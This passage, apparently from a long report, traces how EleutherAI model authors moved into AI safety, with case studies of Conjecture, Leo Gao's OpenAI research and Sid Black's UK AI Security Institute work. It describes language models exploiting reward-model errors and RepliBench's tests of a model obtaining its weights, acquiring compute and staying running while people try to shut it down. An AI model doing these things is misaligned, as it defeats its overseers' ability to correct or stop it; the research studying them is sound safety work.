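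Biderman doesn't fit a single category because she runs an institute that EleutherAI divides into open-source AI, science and safety. Shivanshu Purohit, one of the three people EleutherAI chose to run the new institute, also had a post at Stability AI in 2023 and is no longer on the staff page. His present job is missing from the table, which is one of the more interesting gaps because he had credited EleutherAI with turning him towards AI safety.

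Aviya Skowron wrote Pythia's documentation and is now EleutherAI's head of policy and ethics, a job that covers data licensing, data governance and AI policy. Knowing how a model was made is useful in that work, but the job doesn't require the ability to train one.

The institute's interpretability team also does most of its safety research. None of the team's three members co-authored any of the four releases.

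Hallahan's account of leaving, in *About Me*, is quite unlike the anniversary posts. He volunteered for two years, helped to build GPT-NeoX-20B and left against his own wishes because of "various personal and interpersonal circumstances". He and a few other EleutherAI regulars then founded Panverse Robotics. They first sought investment for a plan to equip robots with neural networks that represent 3D scenes. They got far with the pitch but didn't get the funding, and turned to a consumer service for 3D scenes. Larger companies reached the market first, and the founders dissolved the business. Hallahan went back to university to finish his engineering degree and names no current employer.

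Hallahan met his business partners at EleutherAI, and Intel admitted him to a programme for outside developers because of GPT-NeoX-20B, which brought him free hardware. Neither led him to safety work. He had been interested in robots long before EleutherAI, and had spent seven years as his team's programmer in school robotics competitions. People with an early interest in safety may likewise have used what they gained at EleutherAI to return to that interest.

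### How large the safety share is

There are two simple ways to deal with the unknowns. If s people work in safety, k have a known type of work and n are in the group, then

share with unknowns left out = s / k,

share with unknowns counted as not in safety = s / n.

The second is a minimum. The maximum is (s + n − k) / n, which counts every unknown person as working in safety.

| Group | People (n) | Known work (k) | Safety (s) | Unknowns left out | Unknowns counted as not in safety | Maximum |
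|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four releases | 27 | 13 | 4 | 31% | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 17 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 18% | 59% |
| Pythia | 13 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 8% | 54% |

Five people belong to both of the lower groups, so their rows do not add up to the first.

According to the records, the share in safety is between 15 and 67 per cent. The 31 per cent estimate is right only if the 14 untraced people resemble the 13 traced ones, and they probably don't. Founders are easy to trace because people write about them, and so are those who stayed at EleutherAI, because the institute lists its staff. People who took ordinary programming jobs are harder to trace, and those who do safety research for companies that seldom name their employees may be too.

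The group is also so small that a single judgement can change the shares considerably. If Schoelkopf's work at Anthropic is in safety, the overall share working in safety becomes 36 per cent if unknowns are left out, or 19 per cent if they are counted as not in safety. The Pythia share nearly doubles, to 25 or 15 per cent. Counting Biderman as well, because she oversees EleutherAI's safety research, would raise the overall figures to 43 and 22 per cent.

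The choice of whom to include has a similar effect. Four of the 13 people with known work are still at EleutherAI, and a fifth, Purohit, has no known job since leaving. Of the eight who left and whose next work is known, four went into safety, which is a striking proportion but a very small sample.

All of these figures are probably higher than the share of all machine-learning researchers who work on safety. Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that far fewer people at the large AI companies worked mainly on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities. But a high share wouldn't show that building models caused anyone to choose safety, because people already interested in safety could have been more likely to join the projects.

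### Founders and everyone else

The share is very different without the three founders. O'Brien is the only one of the other 24 authors with a confirmed safety job, which is one in ten of those whose work is known and 4 per cent of all 24. Some of the 14 whose work is unknown may well work on safety too, and finding three or four who do would change these shares substantially. So far, the table gives little support to the idea that people came to EleutherAI to build models and left as safety researchers.

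GPT-NeoX-20B has a larger share of authors in safety than Pythia, mostly because the founders worked on GPT-NeoX-20B and had left before Pythia. Excluding the founders, none of the seven GPT-NeoX-20B authors with known work is in safety, compared with one of seven for Pythia.

Another comparison leaves out the five people who worked on both models. Of those who worked only on GPT-NeoX-20B, three of the six with known jobs went into safety, compared with one of three who worked only on Pythia. Assigning the four safety jobs at random among these nine people would give the GPT-NeoX-20B group at least three of them about six times in ten. The Pythia authors have also had a year less to change careers because their project ended later.

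The division of labour within GPT-NeoX-20B is more revealing because it separates engineering from an interest in alignment. Of the five people who worked on the training infrastructure, Black went into safety, while Biderman, Hallahan and Anthony did not, by the table's definitions. Samuel Weinbach's later jobs are unknown. Of the four who wrote the section on alignment, Gao and Leahy went into safety, and the later jobs of Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell are unknown.

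Both of the traced alignment authors ended up working in safety, compared with one of the four traced infrastructure engineers. We would expect this if interest decided where people went and skill decided what they could do there. But if three safety jobs were assigned at random among these six people, there would be a one-in-five chance that both alignment authors got one. The result could easily be luck, and a few more traced careers would be enough to strengthen or overturn it.

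Twice as many authors in the table are known to do other work as are known to work in safety, so the well-known cases are not typical. The numbers are too small to show whether working on a training run made anyone more likely to go into safety, and a precise percentage would overstate what is known.

### The groups that left for other work

Author lists also omit people who never worked on a language-model release. Conjecture (2022) described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni and formerly independent researchers, yet Leahy and Black are the only two of the 27 confirmed to have gone there. Some of the untraced authors may have joined them. Other early staff may have come through discussions on EleutherAI's server or through its other projects. If so, the table undercounts the people who went from EleutherAI into safety, though its entries for the model builders are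 unaffected.

When EleutherAI announced its institute in 2023, it named three groups that had left to start their own organisations. Only Conjecture was set up mainly to work on alignment. Tanishq Abraham founded MedARC to apply large AI models to medicine. Louis Castricato founded CarperAI in the spring of 2022 because nobody was building an open equivalent of InstructGPT, OpenAI's model trained to follow instructions.

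CarperAI worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. The method is difficult to run on large models, so CarperAI wrote software called trlX to make it easier. Within eight months, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers.

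Whether this was safety work depends on the definition. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) presents reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to align models with human preferences. Companies also use the method to turn raw language models into assistants that people will pay for, and CarperAI wanted every academic and commercial laboratory to be able to use it. Tow, Biderman and Anthony, three of the paper's eight authors, had also built GPT-NeoX-20B. Their experience with large training runs would have been directly useful, since much of the difficulty was in scaling the method up.

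More of EleutherAI's image researchers went to Stability AI than anywhere else, and their careers show how skill can lead to jobs outside safety. In July 2021 OpenAI published image-generating models that it considered safe to release because they could draw only a fixed set of categories. Within six days, an EleutherAI member known as RiversHaveWings had combined one with CLIP, a model that judges how well a picture matches a caption. The combination could draw whatever a user described. It was worse than OpenAI's best system, but it avoided the tens or hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours needed to train one from scratch.

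Over the following months the group trained its own image models. Stability AI let the people it hired keep publishing openly, and some still collaborated with EleutherAI, but research on image generation gradually moved off the server. Although the company drew volunteers away from EleutherAI, it also supported EleutherAI's reorganisation and paid for the computing for Pythia, which brought in others.

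Some of the volunteers also moved into biology. Phil Wang, one of GPT-Neo's authors, worked with Eric Alcaide to reproduce AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their project became the starting point for OpenBioML, a separate community for open research on AI and biology. Aran Komatsuzaki, who had designed GPT-J, led a project at EleutherAI on a different type of language model and started a small community to collect training data for mathematical and scientific reasoning. Wang's and Komatsuzaki's later employers are untraced, but their next projects were not about safety.

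## Case study: Conjecture, the alignment startup founded by EleutherAI members

Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture in London with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. Conjecture launched in March 2022 as a business that would do alignment research and sell software to help pay for it. Leahy and Black, two of GPT-Neo's five authors, now directed a safety organisation's research and could draw on their experience at EleutherAI.

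### Why they started a company

Leahy had found that volunteers would not do boring work, but he and Black could have solved that problem by joining an existing laboratory. When adamShimi (2022) invited questions about the company in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, the day after its announcement, someone asked why they hadn't. Leahy answered that their research ideas were too different from those of other groups, and that a newcomer to a laboratory cannot ask for a team to pursue such ideas.

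He also said that Conjecture would train its own language models so that it could control its experiments, compare models of different sizes and study how they change during training. He wrote that the founders had a lot of experience of this from EleutherAI, so he didn't expect it to take up "an inordinate amount of developer hours". This is a clear claim that experience from EleutherAI would carry over to Conjecture, but it was a forecast by a chief executive who was recruiting at the time.

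Leahy said in April 2022 that the company had been in the making for close to a year, so the founders must have been planning it by about spring 2021, months before the GPT-NeoX-20B run began that November. They had the idea of working on alignment before the run, though it may have made them better at training models.

Leahy had also trained a language model before EleutherAI existed. As a student in 2019, he announced that he had reproduced GPT-2, but his largest model was weaker than OpenAI's smallest. He later explained that his scoring code was faulty and that he had mixed test data into the training data. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper doesn't credit him with work on that model's training or evaluation.

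### Money and staff

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors. The investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture's founders kept complete control of the company.

Leahy told adamShimi's readers that charitable funders of AI safety had seemed a poor fit for Conjecture. They mostly gave small or medium-sized grants and were wary of giving millions to an unproven team with unusual ideas. Venture capitalists set fewer conditions. EleutherAI's well-known models probably helped Conjecture with these investors, but the connection was partly a burden among safety researchers. Leahy said some of them had raised concerns about the founders' history at EleutherAI.

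Conjecture started with three founders and five employees. Its announcement counted EleutherAI alumni together with formerly independent researchers, so it doesn't show how many of the five came from EleutherAI. At least one more author of GPT-NeoX-20B, Kyle McDonell, worked there at some point in 2022. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) thanks McDonell as a member of Conjecture's staff.

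Three of the 27 model authors are now known to have worked at Conjecture. The acknowledgement doesn't describe McDonell's job. If it was in safety research, five of the 14 authors whose work is known went into safety, or 36 per cent, up from 31 per cent.

### The polytope lens

Conjecture's main interpretability project in its first months addressed the difficulty of understanding a neural network one unit at a time, since many units respond to unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a unit in an image classifier that reacts to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers often look instead for directions, which are fixed combinations of many units, in the hope that each direction stands for one thing.

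Interpreting a network through directions also has a weakness. If the direction of a layer's activation vector carries the meaning and its length carries only the strength, then doubling all the activations in the layer should not change the meaning. But when the team scaled up the activations produced by a picture of a cougar, the classifier changed its answer to cheetah.

The cause is the step that makes a network more than a long multiplication. In many networks this is the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with one input x and two units:

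f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

When the input x is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the output is x. Above 1, both are on, and the output is 2 − x. The output follows a different straight line in each of these three regions. Doubling the input from 0.8 to 1.6 moves it into another region, and the output drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

The same holds with thousands of inputs. Each unit in a layer divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, on one side of which it is on. Together the boundaries cut the space into many-sided regions called polytopes. Within any one of them the set of active units is fixed, so a network with one hidden layer computes

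f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where the W's and b's are learned numbers and D is a table that has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Since D does not change inside the region, the whole expression reduces to a single linear map plus a constant. Further layers add more boundaries, which bend where they meet earlier ones.

Each region, or polytope, has a code, a list of ones and zeros that records which units are on. The codes of two neighbouring polytopes differ in one digit, and in a large network switching one unit on or off usually changes the output only slightly. Black and colleagues therefore proposed that a group of neighbouring polytopes, in which the network processes inputs in nearly the same way, might be a better unit of explanation than a neuron or a direction.

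The Conjecture team tested the proposal on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the smallest version of GPT-2. If the proposal is right, inputs with similar codes should have similar meanings. The team grouped GPT-2's activations on text from the Pile and read the examples in each group. Most groups had a single recognisable theme, such as strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state, and grouping by code alone also worked. But the directions the team extracted from the same model by a standard method also mostly had a single meaning, which left less need for polytopes.

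The proposal also implies that a trained network should put more boundaries between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. To check this, the team counted the digits that differed between two pictures' codes and divided by the distance between their activations. Only the trained network had denser boundaries between classes than within them. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance, and it grew in later layers.

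The cougar problem proved harder. Black and colleagues expected the classifier to change its answer where boundaries were crowded together. They found a crowded shell when they scaled activations down towards zero, but the answer also changed when they scaled activations up, where boundaries were sparse. Language models were also difficult to analyze because GPT-2 uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, which blurs the edges of its regions, and the team had not worked out how to treat attention. They weren't sure the gains were worth the added complexity.

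Very little of this work required experience with pretraining. Other people had trained all the networks, and none was an EleutherAI model. The mathematics came from earlier theoretical work, mainly by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, and other researchers had already grouped inputs by their codes in a small network in 2015. EleutherAI contributed the Pile, some familiarity with the inside of a transformer, and a contact in Leo Gao, one of the many people who gave feedback.

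Of the 11 authors, only Black and Leahy had worked on EleutherAI's model releases, which included GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX. Lee Sharkey, who led the paper with Black, had not. Neither had Alfour, Leo Grinsztajn, Eric Winsor, Dan Braun, Jacob Merizian, Kip Parker, Carlos Ramón Guevara or Beren Millidge, though some of them may have used EleutherAI's server. Sharkey went on to lead Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders. These outlasted polytopes as a research tool, and researchers were still using them in 2026.

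### Language models as simulators

Conjecture's most widely read early work, the 2022 post *Simulators*, had no experiments. Much of alignment theory concerns agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. *Simulators*, which two people published under the shared pseudonym janus, argues that a model like GPT is better understood as something that can imitate many agents without being any one of them. It calls the imitated characters and processes simulacra.

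If a prompt opens with a chess player explaining how to win, the model continues in the voice of someone who wants to win. With a different opening, it continues as someone who wants to lose gracefully. The wish to win belongs to the character, and the model has only been trained to predict what comes next. On this view, a researcher assessing whether a model is dangerous should ask which characters a prompt can produce, as well as what goals the model itself has.

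In its alignment section, which Leahy helped write, the GPT-NeoX-20B paper similarly describes large language models as a poor match for the usual picture of a coherent agent, because the goals they seem to pursue vary and conflict with the prompt. The paper gives this as one reason to try new kinds of alignment experiments. Conjecture turned this idea into a research direction, and *Simulators* developed it into a general account of what such models are.

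The idea therefore passed from EleutherAI to Conjecture, or at least circulated at both. But it came from the part of the paper written mostly by people who had not trained the model. Anyone who spent long enough writing prompts for GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service could have noticed the same behaviour, but EleutherAI provided people to discuss it with.

### Conjecture's own verdict

Conjecture (2022) reviewed its first eight months that November and judged most of its work a failure by its own standard of real progress on alignment. It called the practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible" because nobody could yet do anything new with them. *Simulators* had been popular, but experienced alignment researchers who already had their own intuitions about GPT did not find it helpful. The company thought it had spent months too long on both. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted the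 review under their own names, so Black was publicly judging the polytope paper he had co-led.

Conjecture was much happier with its engineering. A small team had built software to run large language models and examine their internals. The company considered this software comparable to that of many large industrial labs, and better in some respects. EleutherAI also described Conjecture as building tools to train models quickly.

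Conjecture's infrastructure came together quickly and its research didn't, which is what we would expect if the founders brought engineering skill with them. The inference is weaker because Conjecture evaluated its own software, with no outside test. Conjecture was also advertising for infrastructure engineers with supercomputing experience when it launched, so the people who built the software may have learned their skills elsewhere.

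### The critique of 2023

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture that advised most people to work elsewhere. They addressed it to people in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the field's money and staff. By then the company had at least 22 employees, about a third of whom worked on products such as Verbalize, a transcription program.

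They considered the research low in quality and wrote that, taken together, it would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a full conference paper. They found the assumptions unclear and the evidence selective. They thought *Simulators* was useful to newcomers, but said that most language model researchers were already thinking along similar lines and that it offered neither arguments nor experiments to support its boldest claims.

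The critics attributed this partly to inexperience. Leahy had an undergraduate degree in computer science and about two years of professional work in machine learning. Nobody in the leadership had produced an advance in alignment comparable to those of Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback before founding his own research group. Leahy and Black's experience of running a research organisation came mainly from EleutherAI, a collective they had left partly because it lacked structure. The critics thought Alfour, who had managed more than 30 people, was better prepared to run a growing company.

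The critics also compared Conjecture with Redwood Research, another alignment group, and thought Redwood had done better work. Redwood had hired mostly people without previous research experience in machine learning. If a year or two of building models at EleutherAI were a large advantage in alignment research, Conjecture should have produced the better work. The comparison is rough because the groups differed in leadership, funding and subject, and the ranking is the critics' opinion.

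Conjecture's executives called the assessment a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it dealt largely with abandoned plans and drew on confidential discussions with funders. The critics replied that more than 90 per cent of it rested on public information and their own impressions. The executives did agree that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so in public. They offered to debate anyone about their strategy.

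One reader defended the company on different grounds, arguing that by late 2022 it was deliberately publishing short, preliminary experiments in search of one promising idea, so it made little sense to judge them as finished papers. The critics answered that $10 million and 20 people was a lot to commit to such a search before seeing results.

Much of the rest of the criticism concerned Leahy's trustworthiness, partly on the word of unnamed sources, and whether EleutherAI had sped up the race to build powerful AI by helping Stability AI get started. The weakness of the research is more relevant to what people learned from training models than either of these, because both sides accepted it. Learning to train language models did not prepare the founders to choose worthwhile questions about them or to test the answers, and EleutherAI had few experienced alignment researchers to teach them.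 The critics noted that GPT-J had made valuable safety research possible, and their examples came from university groups that had not built it.

### Cognitive emulation and the end of the company

In November 2022 Conjecture turned to a new plan, which it called cognitive emulation. It aimed to build systems of limited ability that reason in steps a person could follow, so that users would know what the systems could do and why. Most developers instead train one very general model and then find out what it can do.

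Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* contrasts the two approaches. On what it calls the risky default path, a developer trains the most powerful model possible to serve as a central brain, then gives it tools and freedom to act. Under cognitive emulation, engineers split a task into components, train models for specific, predictable jobs, and use language models sparingly. For example, a company might automate insurance claims as a chain of small steps that a person can check one at a time.

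The critics thought the plan was extremely ambitious, and hard to judge because Conjecture withheld the details. The company had a strict policy against spreading research that might speed up dangerous AI. Many of its interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change.

Cognitive emulation also made less use of what the volunteers had learned at EleutherAI. They had learned to train a single general model as large as their hardware allowed, and Conjecture now saw that kind of model as the danger. Some of their skills would still apply to training smaller, specialised models. By December 2024 Conjecture was describing its approach as "cognitive software", which suggests work closer to software engineering than to pretraining.

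Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. Black had already moved to the UK government's AI institute to test models.

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people, arguing that it could cause human extinction. Leahy's years at EleutherAI and Conjecture give him credibility when he makes that case to politicians, who may listen more readily to someone who has built language models. The campaign benefits from this reputation without needing him to train another model.

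### What Leahy has said about releasing models

Leahy's position on open release had shifted before EleutherAI. In 2019 he planned to publish his full copy of GPT-2, but others talked him out of it, and he released it a week after OpenAI published the original. By 2021 he was defending EleutherAI's releases as good for safety research.

He still defended them when he launched Conjecture. He referred adamShimi's readers to the reasons he had given at EleutherAI, and added that the group had never had a policy of releasing everything. Conjecture would keep its research and models private by default and publish them case by case, because it is easier to release something later than to undo a release.

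In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Conjecture went further in a reply to its critics that year, saying that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, even though OpenAI had kept the weights private. Conjecture also objected to the critics treating EleutherAI's releases as rash. It argued that those models were small and came out before DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research, which showed how much a model of a given size could gain from more training text.

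His case for releasing GPT-Neo and its successors depended on their being too weak to do much harm, and EleutherAI had said in 2021 that it would not publish a model of truly unprecedented size. The same reasoning gave less support to publishing models as they grew more capable, so his later position was not simply a reversal.

By 2026 he was arguing for government control of the technology. IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* reports that he wants stronger oversight of advanced AI and compares it to nuclear weapons, which governments do not leave to open competition. Controls that strict would be very hard to combine with open weights, because nobody can recall weights after they are released.

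## Case studies: later safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Conjecture's founders had to build an organisation before they could do research in it. Leo Gao and Hailey Schoelkopf joined companies that already had experienced researchers and very large computers. After Conjecture, Sid Black joined a government institute with its own engineers and access to a supercomputer. Gao and Black have published enough about their methods for a step-by-step comparison of their later work with what each did at EleutherAI, but much less is public about Schoelkopf's work.

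### When a reward stops being a good guide

In October 2022, eight months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which examined a weakness of training from human feedback. The reward model, which scores answers in place of people, makes mistakes, and with enough training the language model starts to exploit them. For example, if people often preferred the longer of two answers, the language model may learn to write needlessly long ones.

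To find out when the harm begins, the researchers had to measure the quality of a great many answers. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project instead. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those choices, optimised a language model against each one, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

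They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, the answers drift away from what the original model would have written. The researchers measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

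where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R, as judged by the gold model, followed these formulas:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. For best-of-n, the drift depends only on the number of answers, n: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. A reward of 1 is an improvement of one standard deviation in the gold model's scores.

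| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 15.12 | 3.89 | 0.86 |

With these values, the true reward peaks at about 1,400 answers, where d = α/2β. Beyond that, the small reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

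Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still made accurate predictions when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the researchers could optimise against them for longer before the answers got worse. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests that developers can raise the true reward by retraining the reward model along the way. If they cover the distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, the reward is about 1.0 with one reward model and 2.7 with two. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the coefficients stay the same at every step, which they had not tested. They also treated the gold model's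 scores as the truth, so their results leave out cases in which an answer fools the human judges.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula from Gao's study to newer methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls Gao's study its closest empirical predecessor and notes that Gao and his co-authors varied the amount of preference data without finding a law for its effect.

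Every model in this study began as one of OpenAI's existing GPT-3 models, so Gao did not need to pretrain any. The reinforcement learning used an algorithm that John Schulman and others had published in 2017, and the method for estimating best-of-n scores came from a 2021 project that Jacob Hilton had worked on. Gao's most relevant experience from EleutherAI was in evaluation. He had helped to write the evaluation harness and test GPT-NeoX-20B, so he had seen how much a score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. The GPT-NeoX-20B team had also run scaling experiments, but Gao was not one of the four people credited with them.

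The study has a clearer link to EleutherAI through the people involved. Schulman had commented on a draft of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper before he and Gao wrote the study together. Gao and his co-authors thank Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who had helped Gao write the alignment section of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. There is no evidence that Schulman's comments led to Gao's job, but the two had come into contact through EleutherAI's model by then.

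### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Two years later, Gao's work looked much more like EleutherAI's engineering. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4's activations. They belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

Earlier sparse autoencoders charged a price for every active feature, and researchers adjusted the price until roughly the right number stayed on. Gao's team set the number directly. Their encoder computes

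z = TopK(W(x − b)),

where x is the list of activations and W and b are learned numbers. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to reduce the error in the rebuilt activations.

Large autoencoders also tend to accumulate dead features, which stop responding to any input during training. In the team's tests, up to 90 per cent of features died without preventive measures. To prevent this, the team started each feature with matching input and output weights, and added a small term to the training objective that made dead features help correct the remaining error. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens, only 7 per cent of features were dead.

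The team trained autoencoders of many sizes and fitted a formula for the error L that remains after full training with n features, k of them active:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k).

L is the autoencoder's error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,000 features and 0.30 for 16 million. The second figure is a prediction for a fully trained autoencoder, which the team lacked the resources to produce at that size. The last term does not depend on n, so no number of features would bring the error below about 0.20. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

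An autoencoder can rebuild activations with low error and still lose information that GPT-4 uses, so the team put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4 and measured its loss on text. With the 16-million-feature autoencoder, the loss was what a model would reach with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining computation. The team preferred this comparison to a common measure by which the autoencoder preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. The common measure compares the result with setting the activations to zero, which wrecks the model, so even a poor autoencoder scores well.

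That comparison requires knowing how loss falls as computation grows, which anyone who has worked on pretraining would have reason to know. Gao studied this part of the evaluation himself, and he had met this kind of problem at EleutherAI with MMLU.

The engineering was even closer to that of GPT-NeoX-20B. The largest autoencoder was too big for one GPU, so the team divided its weight matrices 512 ways, using the same Megatron method as the GPT-NeoX-20B team. Each GPU held only some of the features, so the GPUs had to exchange their highest values to find the top k overall. The team also wrote low-level code that skipped most of the multiplications by zero. A simple version would have run about ten times slower at the largest sizes. They chose learning rates by extrapolating from experiments on small autoencoders.

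According to the paper's list of contributions, Gao wrote the training code, worked on the low-level code and on splitting the model across GPUs, and ran most of the scaling experiments. This is the best evidence that he later used the kind of skill people could learn at EleutherAI. But the GPT-NeoX-20B paper credits five other people with that model's training infrastructure. Gao was one of GPT-Neo's five authors, so he may have learned to split a model across chips while the team struggled with Mesh TensorFlow. He could also have learned it at OpenAI, where he had spent about two years by the time of the later paper.

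### Models with most of their weights set to zero

A sparse autoencoder describes an ordinary model in a form that is easier to interpret, but the description can be wrong. Gao next trained models that were easier to interpret from the start. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose units each have only a few connections, so that a person could trace them.

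They used a design close to GPT-2's, usually with eight layers. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and kept fewer as training went on, usually until halfway through the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at many points in the model.

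The team pretrained these models from scratch on 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other OpenAI models. It then gave them 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

The team identified the circuit for a task, the part of the model that does it, by searching for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. When the team froze only the circuit, performance collapsed, which confirmed that the model relied on the circuit.

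The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark and another records which kind it is. Later in the model, an attention head attends to the mark and copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit checks whether a list in the code sits inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for an unnested one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the researchers had learned something from the circuit about models they could not interpret directly.

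*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. The researchers could individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. The method came from one of EleutherAI's founders, and the researchers tested it using EleutherAI's Pythia-70M as one of the ordinary models.

The main drawback is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered weights mostly cannot use the faster hardware. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the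 circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They hope to get round this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. A sparse model covering only a narrow subject, such as deception, might be feasible to train even for a very capable system.

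Of Gao's three projects, this one depends most on pretraining. The method changes how training proceeds, so there was no suitable model to download. The models were much smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, so keeping an unusual training run stable was harder than fitting them onto machines. The team tested the effect of each setting and had to stop units from dying.

The new project needed its own training text and a tokeniser with only 2,048 tokens. Gao had done both kinds of work before, as first author of the paper describing the Pile and as a contributor to the GPT-NeoX-20B tokeniser. The team also had to choose tasks whose answers would each be a single token. These steps are routine for people who pretrain models, but someone who had only studied finished models would have had to learn them.

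One episode closely resembles the unintended layer normalisation in GPT-NeoX-20B. Gao's team discovered that a mistake in their code was removing some weights on the wrong schedule. They tested a corrected version, found it very slightly worse, and left the mistake in. Gao is first author, but he and his colleagues do not say who did what, so his share of the training is unknown.

### Black's tests of self-copying AI

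Black's best-known work at the UK AI Security Institute concerns whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides this task into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, running them on new machines, getting the money or computing power to do so, and staying in operation while people try to shut the copies down. It tests these abilities with 20 groups of tasks. In one, a model has to open a cloud-computing account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to install a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same.

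If a model cannot do the component tasks, it probably cannot copy itself unaided. Success on every task would be weaker evidence that it can, because the model would still have to combine them in the real world.

The best model passed the institute's mark on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when the testers used only the hardest versions, according to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is

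1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

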